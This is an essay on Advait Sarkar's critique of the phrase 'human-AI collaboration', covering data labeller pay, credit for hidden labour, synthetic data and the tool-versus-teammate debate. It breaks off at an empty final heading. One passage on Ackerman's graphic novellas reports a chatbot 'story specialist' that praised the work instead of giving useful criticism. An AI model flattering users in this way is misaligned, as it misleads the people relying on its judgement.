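# Advait Sarkar's critique of the phrase "human-AI collaboration"

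## The paper and the phrase it objects to

"Human-AI collaboration" is a common phrase for what people do when they use an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It describes the person and the program as working together. The phrase is familiar in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them, and is closely related to the terms "teammate" and "partner". In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Advait Sarkar (2023) objected to all three. He argued that a program is not a collaborator, that calling it one takes credit from the people whose work trained it, and that researchers should call AI a tool or an instrument. The eight-page paper is polemical and mostly about labour.

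Sarkar signed the paper with two affiliations, the University of Cambridge and University College London. He is also a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Cambridge, according to *Dr Advait Sarkar*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. He was working at Microsoft by 2017, when he mentioned the move in a note published by CSAR, a Cambridge society that had given him an award for his doctoral work. On his website, Sarkar claims a modest part in designing several features of Excel, including Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. So the objection comes from someone who helps build the systems in question and who once used rather similar language himself. The CSAR note, written partly in his voice, describes a system from his doctorate for assessing multiple sclerosis as employing "human-machine co-operation".

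The paper appeared at the 2023 Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems (CHI), which Virginia Tech, in *CHCI Contributions to CHI 2023* (2023), described as the premier international conference in HCI. It was part of alt.chi, a track the organisers set up for controversial and risk-taking work that ordinary peer review tends to pass over. Anyone in the CHI community may volunteer to review an alt.chi submission, under their own name. According to CHI 2023's *alt.chi* page, the chairs then select submissions based on their originality, their coherence, the discussion they provoke, and whether the main track would be unlikely to carry their arguments. The page lists theatre, carnival and graphic novels among the forms of past contributions. Acceptance to alt.chi therefore shows that the chairs found an argument coherent and worth discussing in public, but not that reviewers checked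 a set of findings.

### New Orleans, May 2022

Sarkar wrote the paper in response to the previous year's conference, CHI 2022 in New Orleans, where he heard delegates praise AI systems as "teammates", talk of their "partnerships" with AI and discuss "human-AI collaboration". He noticed an underlying assumption that interacting with an intelligent system is somehow deeper than interacting with a simpler one.

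While in Louisiana he visited Oak Alley, a sugar plantation from the mid-1800s whose owners exploited hundreds of enslaved people. One of them was a gardener known only as Antoine. Pecans grew wild in the region, and people had eaten them since before colonisation, but nobody had managed to cultivate the trees. Antoine found a way to graft them by joining a cutting from one tree to the stock of another. He developed the "papershell" pecan, which can be cracked by hand, and this nut and his grafting technique together made industrial production possible. A later owner of the plantation entered the pecans in the 1876 Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia, where they won an award and were named "Centennial". Antoine received no money or recognition. The delegates were eating the results of this work in pralines, the pecan and sugar sweets that fill the shops of the French Quarter.

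Sarkar tells this story before explaining how companies make AI systems, so that readers will recognise the same pattern there. A skilled person makes something, somebody else owns it and collects the prize, and distant buyers enjoy it without thinking about where it came from. Sarkar calls the general process labour distancing. He later turns to data labellers, the people whom companies pay to mark up the examples from which AI systems learn. He does not equate the two cases, and writes that even at its worst the annotation industry does not approach the coercion of the plantations.

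The story is not evidence about AI, and Sarkar does not offer it as such. It also makes his case look a little stronger than it is. Antoine was one man with one identifiable invention, so anyone can see who deserved the credit. An AI system may learn from thousands of labellers who each contributed a little, and working out what each of them is owed is much harder.

### The agentistic turn

Sarkar calls what he had heard at the conference the *agentistic turn*, the growing habit among HCI researchers of attributing personhood and agency to computer programs. He blames no particular author or group for it. He counted papers to show how common the habit had become. On 11 December 2022, four days before the alt.chi deadline, Google Scholar had indexed more than 2,250 papers containing the exact phrase "human-AI collaboration". Matches on DBLP, a computer science bibliography, had also risen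 steadily, most steeply in the preceding five years.

That is good evidence that the phrase had caught on, but weaker evidence for the turn. AI papers of every kind were multiplying in those years, and Sarkar doesn't say what share of them used the phrase. An exact-phrase search also counts papers that use the phrase to criticise it. And it doesn't show whether a researcher really thinks of the program as an agent or has just adopted the usual label for a topic.

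Sarkar gives a generous account of why researchers adopted the phrase. He says they were responding to a frightening story about automation, in which machines cut people out of the loop, take their jobs and take control. They offered instead a future in which people and AI systems work together, each building on the other's strengths. They wanted to support and empower users, and Sarkar writes that he is not criticising anyone who uses the metaphor in that spirit. He objects that this concern for users leaves out the labellers. Elsewhere he is less charitable. He says that academics need grants and citations, companies need investment and the media need an audience, and that all of them gain by presenting AI as something grander than a tool. He cites no history of the phrase to support the generous explanation, so it is best read as an insider's informed impression.

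### The phrase since 2022

The metaphor may have begun as a way to calm fears of replacement, but Microsoft has since used it in a report that openly discusses replacement. Its *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) laid out three phases in which companies would adopt AI. In the first, AI is an assistant. In the second, AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks with limited supervision) join teams as "digital colleagues" and take on specific jobs at human direction. In the third, agents run entire business processes and people check in as needed. Microsoft wrote that "Digital colleagues aren't just tools—they're teammates". The report also suggested that for some functions the next new hire might be a digital colleague instead of a person, and it found that 33% of the business leaders surveyed were considering cuts in headcount. GeekWire, a technology news site, pointed out that Microsoft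 has a vested interest in promoting the idea of AI as a colleague.

In Microsoft's survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, 52% saw AI as a tool to which they give simple commands and 46% saw it as a "thought partner". The company advised everybody to adopt the second view. A year later, Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) put much more weight on human agency, by which it meant people directing the work and owning the outcome. It still described AI as a "partner" and included collaboration as one of four "modes" of working with it. Even the web page of *Tools for Thought*, the Microsoft research project to which Sarkar belongs, has a summary of one study that recommends recasting AI decision support as a "collaborative partnership".

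Chung (2026) observes in *Collaborating with Artificial Intelligence* that researchers use the phrase "human-AI collaboration" matter-of-factly and have shortened it to an acronym, HAIC. Chung also objects to the phrase, but argues from what collaboration requires rather than from concerns about labour. Real collaborators, in Chung's view, have comparable abilities, join in willingly and have a say in decisions from the start.

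A much larger study shows how loose the word has become. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, over about two weeks that spring. They used a five-level scale of human agency, from the AI acting alone, through equal partnership, to complete human control. In 72% of conversations, the human led and the AI assisted. In another 18.2%, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input, and that share rose above half for some tasks, such as making slide decks. Equal partnership and complete human control together therefore accounted for at most a tenth of the conversations.

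The study's title covers the whole scale, yet when Shao and colleagues describe the dominant pattern in plain terms, they write that people use the AI "as a tool they direct". This description illustrates Sarkar's critique very well, but the study has two limitations. An AI model classified the chats, and the sample contains only ordinary chat, where a person has to type something before anything happens. It leaves out Anthropic's agent products, where the human share of the work may well be smaller.

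### The title and the thesis

Sarkar took his title from *Enough with 'In-The-Wild'* (2016), in which Ssozi-Mugarura, Reitmaier and two colleagues, all at the University of Cape Town, objected to HCI's habit of describing studies outside the laboratory as research "in the wild". The paper grew out of a conversation about a reviewer's request that one of them, a Ugandan doctoral researcher who worked with rural communities in Uganda, relate her work to the "in the wild" literature. She felt that she could not use the term because her method included reporting her findings back to the people she had studied, and from an African perspective "wild" suggests the jungle and the uncivilised.

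Sarkar says briefly that "in the wild" comes from an era of anthropology that considered African societies wild. The Cape Town paper gives a more exact history, which supports his argument better. Ssozi-Mugarura and colleagues trace the HCI usage to Yvonne Rogers, who took it from Edwin Hutchins's 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*. Hutchins meant only to contrast the laboratory with the everyday world. None of these writers set out to insult anyone, so any harm the term does is independent of motive, and Sarkar thinks of "collaboration" in the same way.

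The parallel is imperfect because the Cape Town group objected to what a term suggests about the people it describes, whereas Sarkar objects that a term leaves people out. The group also declined to propose a replacement. They were reluctant to choose words for a research community they didn't belong to, and they thought that blindly swapping labels would waste a chance to reflect on how language shapes relations between researchers and the people they study. Sarkar does propose a replacement, so he has to defend that as well as his objection.

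Sarkar argues, first, that the phrase is inaccurate, because an AI system does not behave in all important respects as a human collaborator does, and nobody speaks of collaborating with a hammer or a piano. Second, he argues that it misplaces credit. The root meaning of "collaborate" is to labour together, and Sarkar says the machine's share of the labour comes from people, above all data labellers, so human-AI collaboration is really collaboration among humans, "distanced and disguised". Third, he argues that "tool" or "instrument" would be more accurate and fairer to those people. He would accept "collaborator" or "partner" from anyone who insists on it, provided they acknowledge the people whose skills and knowledge the system replays. He also grants that new terminology will not solve all the problems he describes.

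A reader can accept some of the three claims without accepting the others. Chung's objection is a version of the first and does not rely on the second. A reader who accepts the first two may still wonder whether "tool" is any fairer, since that word does not mention the labellers either.

Responsibility for an AI system's mistakes is not among the three. CSaP's profile says the paper shows how the collaborator metaphor "obscures responsibility, labour, and power", but Sarkar writes about labour and credit. The concern about responsibility comes mostly from other writers who also prefer "tool".

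The paper is an argumentative essay that draws on history, journalism and other researchers' interviews. The only figures Sarkar gathered himself are counts of the phrase. He ran no experiment to test whether calling AI a collaborator changes what people think or do. In July 2023 he wrote a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit organisation. He asserted there that the language people use about AI shapes how they think about it, and through that how societies divide up labour, credit and reward. In the same summary, he listed how the collaboration metaphor affects the way people interact with AI systems as a question for further research.

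## The argument from hidden labour

Sarkar's complaint about credit depends on his claim that people, mainly data labellers, do the AI's share of the labour. He leads up to this claim by comparing AI with ordinary software.

### From two parties to three

With ordinary software, it is fairly easy to see who did what. Adobe's programmers get paid and credited for writing Photoshop, and a designer who uses it to make a poster gets paid and credited for the poster. Sarkar calls this the tool model of credit. He compares it to a blacksmith making a chisel that a sculptor then uses. Both do creative work, and each gets credit for their own part.

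AI adds a third party, the data labeller. An AI system learns to recognise a face or a defective item from examples that labellers have marked up, rather than from written rules. Some of the skill in the finished product therefore comes from the labellers, and the tool model does not account for them.

Sarkar argues that an AI system replays human judgements, often subjective ones, rather than uncovering a law of nature. He takes this idea from Alan Blackwell's *Objective functions* (2019), an essay on the subjectivity built into machine learning. It answers a possible objection that labellers only record facts, as an astronomer's assistant might note down the position of a planet. Sarkar traces the view that AI uncovers laws back to astronomy. Carl Friedrich Gauss used statistics to work out the position of the dwarf planet Ceres from imperfect observations. Ceres had a real position, so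 the observations could be wrong about it. Adolphe Quetelet then applied the same thinking to human beings and treated individuals as flawed copies of an "average man". Sarkar believes that this way of thinking survives in AI and helps to hide the labellers, because people who think a system has discovered a law see no need to thank those who supplied the examples.

The word "replay" fits some tasks better than others. Whether a passage is abusive is a matter of judgement, and a filter trained on such judgements does repeat them. The word fits less well when a system detects pedestrians in photographs, because whether a pedestrian is present is mostly a matter of fact. A trained system also handles cases that no labeller saw, which a recording cannot do.

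The last step of the argument is that when people attribute agency to machines, they take it away from those whose agency the machines replay. This treats credit as a fixed quantity, so that the labellers lose whatever the machine gains. But the labellers in Sarkar's examples had no public credit to lose, so the word "collaborator" can at most help to keep them from getting any. That weaker claim is enough for his purposes, though settling it requires experiments.

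Sarkar also answers a blunter objection from the founder of Infolks, an Indian labelling company, who compared labelling to the construction of the Burj Khalifa in an interview. The founder said that thousands of labourers made the tower possible, but the engineer gets all the credit, and the labourers are satisfied with their wages. Sarkar replies that labels are made to serve the goals of one particular system and require "intentional creative acts", unlike interchangeable inputs such as the electricity that runs a programmer's computer. In a footnote, he adds that the construction industry may not share credit fairly either.

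The footnote is the better reply. Plenty of labelling leaves little room for creativity. An Indian annotator interviewed for *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) said, "Anyone can do it, a 6th grader can do it". That annotator has a weak claim to credit if the claim rests on creativity. It is much stronger if it rests on the fact that the product could not exist without labellers, but the same reasoning strengthens the bricklayer's claim.

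### The evidence in the paper

The most detailed pay figures that Sarkar cites come from Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME magazine. To build a filter that would stop ChatGPT from producing abusive text, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets, starting in November 2021, to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. Around three dozen of Sama's workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said that the work had scarred them mentally.

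Sama disputed parts of this. It said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, that they labelled 70 passages per shift rather than up to 250, and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. It would not say which jobs paid near the top of its range. The low figures for ordinary labellers seem reliable, since Perrigo had seen payslips and internal documents from both companies.

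The case supports Sarkar's point about pay better than his point about replay. The Kenyan workers' judgements were used to train a filter, while ChatGPT's fluency came mainly from hundreds of billions of words that OpenAI had taken from the internet. So when somebody "collaborates" with ChatGPT on a letter, the human work behind the letter's prose is largely that of people who wrote web pages rather than people who labelled data.

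The wage figure for Infolks is less well supported. In the caption to a photograph of the company's staff, Sarkar gives the starting salary as ₹15,000 a month, then about $200, but doesn't say where the number comes from. He also doesn't compare it with other wages in Kerala, the Indian state where the company is based, so readers can see how cheap the work is for a Western buyer but can't tell much about how the job compares with others nearby.

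Sarkar also argues that developers look down on the people who supply their data. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers who were building AI for places with few resources. These developers relied on farmers, radiologists and other experts for data, but treated them as mere data collectors who repeat standardised tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts, saw them as "corrupt, lazy, non-compliant", and tried to discipline them. Sarkar adds that the developers were often trying to automate part of these experts' work.

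The interviews are evidence of the developers' attitudes, but not of how carefully the experts worked. The case still counts against the Burj Khalifa comparison, since few people would describe an oncologist's reading of a scan as bricklaying. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan recommended that developers create datasets and models jointly with such experts, which would be collaboration between people, in the ordinary sense of the word.

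Defenders of the industry say that labelling helps workers in poor countries start careers in technology. Sarkar calls this picture false, citing a study by Wang and colleagues, who interviewed 25 annotators in India, as well as managers of labelling firms and engineers who used the data. All 25 annotators had studied technology or engineering at university, and their employers had tested them on programming at the job interview, yet none of them ever had to program at work. More than half had expected the job to lead to engineering work in AI. One had moved into data science, thanks to online courses he had taken. Annotators were typically promoted to checking other people's labels after six months, but only two of the 25 had risen beyond senior checker.

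Wang and colleagues also reported that firms set daily quotas by timing a few annotators on a sample and taking the average, then raised the quotas once most annotators could meet them. One annotator's quota went from 30 images a day to 40, 50 and finally 65. None of the annotators received extra pay for extra hours.

This is good evidence for the low ceiling, with the usual limits of a small interview study. A recruitment agency found the participants, and most of them labelled images for self-driving cars. Sarkar omits the findings that fit his account less well. The participants were salaried employees, whose formal jobs could bring pensions and insurance that freelancers on labelling platforms lack. Most felt fairly positive about the work, and they were proud of it. They knew that the systems could not run without them, so in that respect they already saw themselves much as Sarkar would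 like others to see them.

### An hour and a half of coffee

Sarkar places all this in the longer history of labour distancing, which also includes Antoine's pecans. His clearest example comes from *Coffeeland*, Augustine Sedgewick's history of coffee plantations in El Salvador.

American industrialists noticed that coffee helped factory workers keep going, and they commissioned studies to find out how many hours of work a serving would add. Sedgewick combined such figures with the time it took to grow the coffee. A pound of coffee took one and a half hours of work in El Salvador and yielded thirty hours of work in an American factory. Each Salvadoran hour therefore yielded twenty American hours, and because an American hour was also worth far more money, the gain in value was even greater.

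The distance also affected who got protection. In 1956 an American court ruled that coffee breaks benefited employers, who therefore had to pay workers for them. This gave the workers who drank the coffee a new right, but according to Sarkar the time and rights of those who grew it steadily lost value. In his analogy, the labellers are the plantation workers, the labelled dataset is the coffee, and the thirty hours are the office work that AI speeds up. He limits the comparison with plantations but thinks it would be irresponsible to ignore the parallels.

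The analogy works well as an account of who profits, but its arithmetic does not apply to labelling. Somebody drinks a pound of coffee once, whereas a company can use the same labels in every copy of a system for years, so there is no fixed ratio between hours of labelling and hours of office work. Coffee is also an interchangeable commodity, which Sarkar, answering the founder of Infolks, says labels are not.

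He seems aware of the problem, because he moves on to recorded music. In the 1910s and 1920s, American record companies recorded black blues and jazz musicians, sold copies in large numbers, and routinely underpaid the musicians or refused them credit. A record replays a person's skill without that person being there, so it is a closer match for what he believes AI does to knowledge work.

### Training data without labellers

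The argument would weaken if developers could do without labellers. Sarkar considers three ways they might: generating artificial examples, letting a system learn from automatic feedback, and taking data from the open web. He calls all three promising but argues that none can replace human labelling everywhere.

Sarkar gives the example of a system that detects whether somebody is sitting or standing. Developers can train it on synthetic data, in this case computer-generated figures, without filming anybody. But he argues that this works only where people already have a clear mathematical model of the subject, as they do for light and vision.

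That reply is out of date. Nobody has a mathematical model of good prose, but developers now generate prose for training on a huge scale. Wilson, Mair and colleagues' *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) cites Phi-4, a Microsoft language model whose initial training used about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Other AI models had generated and curated around 40% of them. Anthropic states that Claude uses a "constitution", which sets out the values the company wants it to have, to construct many kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations, responses that fit those values, and rankings of possible responses. Companies have also paid human labellers to rank responses.

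Sarkar could answer that this only moves the human work to an earlier stage. A model that writes training data learned to write from human text, and people at Anthropic wrote the constitution with feedback from outside experts. That is true, but a human collaborator also learned from parents, teachers and books, and nobody thinks that working with that person is a disguised collaboration with the teachers. Since having learned from other people doesn't disqualify a collaborator, Sarkar needs his more specific claim, that particular workers did bespoke labour for this product and went unacknowledged. Synthetic data weakens that claim because it replaces a labeller's work with a model's output.

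Automatic feedback has spread too. Sarkar was thinking of games, where a system can play against itself and the score shows how well it is doing. He thought the method would work only in "highly constrained settings". Developers now apply it to mathematics and programming, where a program checks the model's answer against a known result or runs its code against tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Those fields are much wider than games, and people earn their living in them. "Replay" is the wrong word for skills a model learns this way, since no labeller demonstrated the solutions. People still have to write many of the problems and tests, though. Sarkar is also right that the method needs a clear signal of success, which tasks like writing a tactful letter or a fair summary lack.

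His answer on open web data holds up better today. He argues that exploitation still occurs there but is harder to see. Social media companies turn their users into unpaid "digital labourers" whose posts become raw material. Other authors publish under licences that allow reuse, but bigger datasets make better models, so developers have a strong incentive to take unlicensed work as well. Sarkar admits that a strict licensing rule would also do harm, because openly licensed material comes disproportionately from rich, white societies and a model trained only on it would neglect everybody else. He finds it hard to say whether it is worse to leave a community out or to include it without consent.

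For language models, people's writing is a stronger basis for Sarkar's argument than labelling is, because the models' abilities depend so heavily on it. But calling this writing labour stretches the idea of labour. A woman who posts a recipe online has contributed something to a chatbot that gives cooking advice, but she was not working for the company that built it. She may have a claim to acknowledgement or consent, but her claim to a wage is less clear.

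So the premise that the AI's share of the work depends on human labour still holds after all three developments. The narrower premise, that the people doing this labour are mainly data labellers, was reasonable for the face recognisers and content filters in Sarkar's examples, but is doubtful for the chatbots that most people now mean when they talk about collaborating with AI.

AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers as labellers to write and grade answers, at rates far above those in the Sama contracts. The complaint about pay hardly applies to these experts, but the complaint about credit still can, because they can be as anonymous in the finished product as any other labeller. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers use the word "expert", notes that experts with relatively high social standing are less vulnerable to exploitation.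 It also describes researchers' failure to specify what the expertise consists of as a sign of deskilling.

### Pay and conditions in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent evidence concerns workers who are much worse off. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who do small online tasks, such as labelling images and transcribing speech. They earned $1.22 an hour on average, slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01, although 60% had a science or technical degree. Their income from the platforms averaged $58.76 a month, against a minimum wage of about $147, but they spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms. The work is badly paid by the standards of the companies that buy it, and too irregular to live on. Even so, three in four respondents needed it to pay their bills. The most widely used platform among respondents was UHRS, which belongs to Microsoft,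 where Sarkar works.

Wilson and colleagues collected answers from 134 data workers in Kenya, who reported low pay and a lack of compensation for exposure to graphic material. Some were employed directly by large technology companies. OpenAI had told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for the labellers' pay and mental health care, but a company that employs data workers directly cannot say that a contractor is responsible for them.

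Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography for a labelling company. He then began a second job as the human labour behind AI sex bots, exchanging messages with lonely strangers under a series of invented identities. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and he is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care. In his second job, a person did the work attributed to the machine. Sarkar describes an older example of such hidden labour, the automat restaurants of twentieth-century America, where customers bought meals from a wall of coin-operated machines and cooks worked unseen behind it.

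Sarkar writes mainly about poor countries, but similar complaints come from the United States. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the non-profit TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Just over half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. The union has an interest in the result, and the 160 volunteers may not be typical. But the findings suggest that the problem depends on the structure of the industry, with its layers of contractors, as well as on geography.

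There are signs of improvement. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, describes teams that have experimented with new pay structures, mental health support and better communication between engineers and annotators. Experiments by several teams don't show how the typical labeller is doing, though. Sarkar's premise that much of the work is poorly paid and hard on the people who do it still holds for a large part of the workforce.

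His premise that the industry hides these people is also correct, though the wording of research papers is probably a minor cause. Perrigo reported that OpenAI does not disclose the names of its outsourcing firms. The Data Labelers Association is campaigning against what Koebler calls draconian non-disclosure agreements, and the Communications Workers of America describe similar restrictions in the United States. Such agreements may prevent a labeller from saying publicly which system she worked on, regardless of whether researchers call it a collaborator or a tool.

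## Whether AI is a tool, a teammate or neither

Sarkar also thinks the phrase "human-AI collaboration" misdescribes the machine, and he would object to it on that ground even if AI companies named every labeller and paid them all well. He points out that nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer, surgeon-scalpel or pianist-piano collaboration. If AI is a tool too, it is just as odd to speak of collaborating with it.

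### The hammer and the test

The comparison alone proves little, because anyone who calls AI a teammate already denies that it is like a hammer. Sarkar himself acknowledges that language models, unlike hammers, can write stories and poetry. Some writers mark this difference with words such as "supertool" or "cognitive extender". Sarkar asks why people want to mark it at all, and suspects that pride is involved. He cites the ethologist Frans de Waal, who documented how researchers kept underrating animals by testing them only for abilities that resemble human ones. Sarkar thinks people similarly give AI special status because its output resembles their own.

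Sarkar argued that to be a collaborator, AI would have to behave "in all important respects" as a human collaborator does, and that "for now" it almost certainly does not. He gave the example of language. People learn words while seeing, touching and hearing the things the words refer to, but language models learned from text alone, so he concluded that they had no way to learn meaning. He expected this to change as models were trained on more than text.

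*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learn from audio, images and video as well. The reason Sarkar gave for his "no" no longer covers these models, though that doesn't make them collaborators. His test remains, but he never says which respects are important. AI may come closer to passing with each generation if a collaborator must understand the task and adapt to the other person, but better training data may never help if a collaborator must have something at stake or be free to refuse. Sarkar seems unsure whether his "no" is temporary. Soon after "for now", he writes that AI differs from human intelligence in ways that "ought to rule out" all three words, without suggesting that this will change.

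Besides pride, Sarkar blames the self-interest of academia, industry and the media, and he holds the media most responsible for what the public believes. He says journalists present AI as a contest between humans and machines and quote famous intellectuals about it regardless of their expertise. He may well be right about the incentives, but people with a motive to exaggerate can still be correct. Companies can also gain from the word "tool", since people tend to blame the user for an accident with a tool.

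### Supertools and false peers

Several others make arguments similar to Sarkar's, though not in response to him. The best known is Ben Shneiderman, a veteran HCI researcher who was already promoting "supertools" in 2021. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, traces the dispute to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart saw it as a way to augment human abilities. Shneiderman sides with Engelbart. He wants designers to combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control, so that people can take responsibility for what their devices do.

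In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shneiderman (2026) applied this to chatbots by proposing to add a panel of options to the blank box where people type requests. A job applicant could tick "resume" and "concise" instead of having to think of them. Shneiderman says the panel would remove the suggestion of a human-like agent and make it clearer that users are responsible for the results. He doesn't mention Sarkar, and he is concerned with who is responsible for the result rather than who deserves credit for it. A panel suits a job application better than a task that an AI agent works on for hours. Ryen White, a researcher who is more enthusiastic about agents, later wrote to him about these longer, harder tasks.

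Before the talk, Shneiderman told Chirag Shah of the University of Washington that AI is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed but replied that this description might understate AI's effects. In Shah's view, AI, unlike a hammer, changes what its users believe they know and reduces their motivation to learn, because companies deploy it as if it had agency. This is a stronger objection to the hammer comparison than the one about poetry, because Shah agrees with Sarkar that AI is not a collaborator.

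*Oil and Water* (Shah, 2025) goes further than Sarkar, arguing that AI will never be a collaborator in the search for information because it feels no uncertainty, does not develop an understanding over time and has no needs of its own. The point about time is less convincing now. Shah wrote that AI produces its answers in milliseconds, with "no process, only product", but agents now work through long tasks and revise as they go. The point about needs is stronger. Someone who looks up the symptoms of an illness may be frightened of the answer, but Shah sees nothing at stake for the chatbot.

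In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson distinguish real peers from "faux" ones. They think collaborators need a similar status. A machine may have some freedom in how it reaches a goal, but a human always sets the goal, and that human may not be the person working with the machine. An office worker's AI "co-worker" will probably belong to her employer, so they call workplace AI an extension of capital rather than labour. Their concern is for the people who have to work beside the system, while Sarkar's is for those who trained it. Unlike a machine, a human colleague agreed to the job and can leave it, even though an employer sets that colleague's goals too.

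Chung makes willingness a condition of collaboration and complains that researchers ask only whether the human is willing. Asking whether the AI is willing may raise the question of whether it is conscious, and Chung prefers not to rest the case on that. The condition may be too strict, since students assigned to a group project collaborate without much choice.

### The case for teammates

One defender of "teammate" answers Sarkar by name. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reviews the debate within human factors, the field that studies how to design systems around the people who use them. He quotes both the hammer passage and the "all important respects" test. He reports that critics of the tool camp think it confuses a teammate of humans, which only has to cooperate with people on a shared problem, with a human-like teammate, which has to match their abilities.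 To pass Sarkar's test, AI would have to be a human-like teammate, but many of the people he criticises claim only that it can be a teammate of humans.

Some replies to Sarkar compare AI to a search-and-rescue dog. The dog cannot discuss the plan, yet dog and handler work as a team, and the dog is useful because its abilities differ from the handler's. The comparison shows that the test, as Sarkar worded it, is too strict. It also doesn't imply equality, as Sarkar thought the collaboration metaphor did, since nobody thinks the dog is the handler's equal. But a trained dog owes its skill to a trainer, and the people praising the dog may never have heard of that trainer, so Sarkar's complaint about credit applies to dogs too.

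The critics also object that the argument for seeing AI as a tool relies on simple examples. McCarthy lists digital cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots, and Sarkar's hammer is simpler still. None of these examples involves work in which several things happen at once and the machine has to respond to unplanned events. Researchers who take the idea of a machine teammate seriously disagree about how much a machine must do to qualify. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that teammates must share mental models, put the group's needs before their own and trust each other. Others require only that a system make decisions within its domain, respond to new problems and coordinate with people. Many current AI agents would meet that lower standard. McCarthy finds "teammate" compelling partly because humans have about 200,000 years of experience with teams, so an AI system with team skills should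 fit in well. Sarkar could accept this as a reason to build AI that behaves like a teammate without agreeing that the AI is one.

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building machines that learn and think with people*, want to build "partners in thought" that understand us, that we can understand, and that know enough about the world to share common ground with us. In their scheme, people form beliefs about a tool, but a partner also forms beliefs about the person it works with. A programming partner, for instance, would work out what a programmer is trying to achieve and what she doesn't know, rather than just suggest the next line. Collins and colleagues say that existing systems sometimes meet some of these criteria, which is compatible with Sarkar's "for now".

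Ackerman (2025), in *The Workflow as Medium*, describes making two graphic novellas with a team of chatbots in assigned roles. The "story specialist" offered praise instead of useful criticism, so Ackerman added a "Red Team" of chatbots to find fault. Other chatbots taught Ackerman to use layout software. The first book's pages took weeks of struggle to produce, while the second's took about four days. Ackerman kept the final say throughout. This is one person's account, and reusing a template from the first book must explain some of the time saved. Still, the account suggests that thinking in terms of a team can help someone organise work with AI, whether AI is a tool, a teammate or neither.

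Anthropic has the highest hopes for AI as a collaborator. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude and its successors might solve problems that have defeated people for generations, "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant" in the flourishing of civilisation. The company generally prefers to rely on Claude's judgement rather than strict rules, as people do with an experienced professional. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then do it the user's way. Ordinary tools, such as hammers, can't disagree with their users, so a device designed to exercise judgement about its user's instructions is a strange kind of tool. Evans and colleagues could answer that people at Anthropic still chose the values behind that judgement.

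The constitution also illustrates Sarkar's point about credit. Its author list has five named people, then "several Claude models", then "many other contributors". The models have their own entry, while the remaining people are not named in the list.

### Two ways round the choice

The joint activity view drops both "tool" and "teammate". It goes back to David Woods, who argued in 1985 that researchers should study people and machines as a single system and ask how well the whole performs. McCarthy cites a 2019 study in which chemists working alone were right about 66% of the time and an AI system about 72%, but accuracy rose to about 76% when the chemists' intuition guided the system's data-gathering. A researcher can report that result without deciding what to call the AI. McCarthy adopts this way of measuring performance and keeps "teammate" as a design metaphor within it, so the joint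 activity and teammate views can be combined.

But a performance score doesn't show who deserves credit, and it leaves out everybody who contributed before the experiment began. The vocabulary isn't entirely neutral either. Woods called both the human and the machine "cognitive systems", which Sarkar might well regard as the agentistic turn under another name.

Farrell and colleagues avoid the choice differently, by denying that a large model is best understood as an agent. They compare it to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A market price condenses what countless buyers and sellers know into one number, and a large model similarly condenses an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated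 the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues suggest that people see an agent because storytellers have always used imaginary characters to pass on information, and they call chatbots the successors to characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

This view comes close to Sarkar's, which is that human-AI collaboration is really collaboration among humans. For chatbots it improves on his, because it counts the people who wrote the training text as well as those who labelled the data. However, it fits a chatbot writing a cover letter better than one solving a problem that nobody had solved before.

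### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

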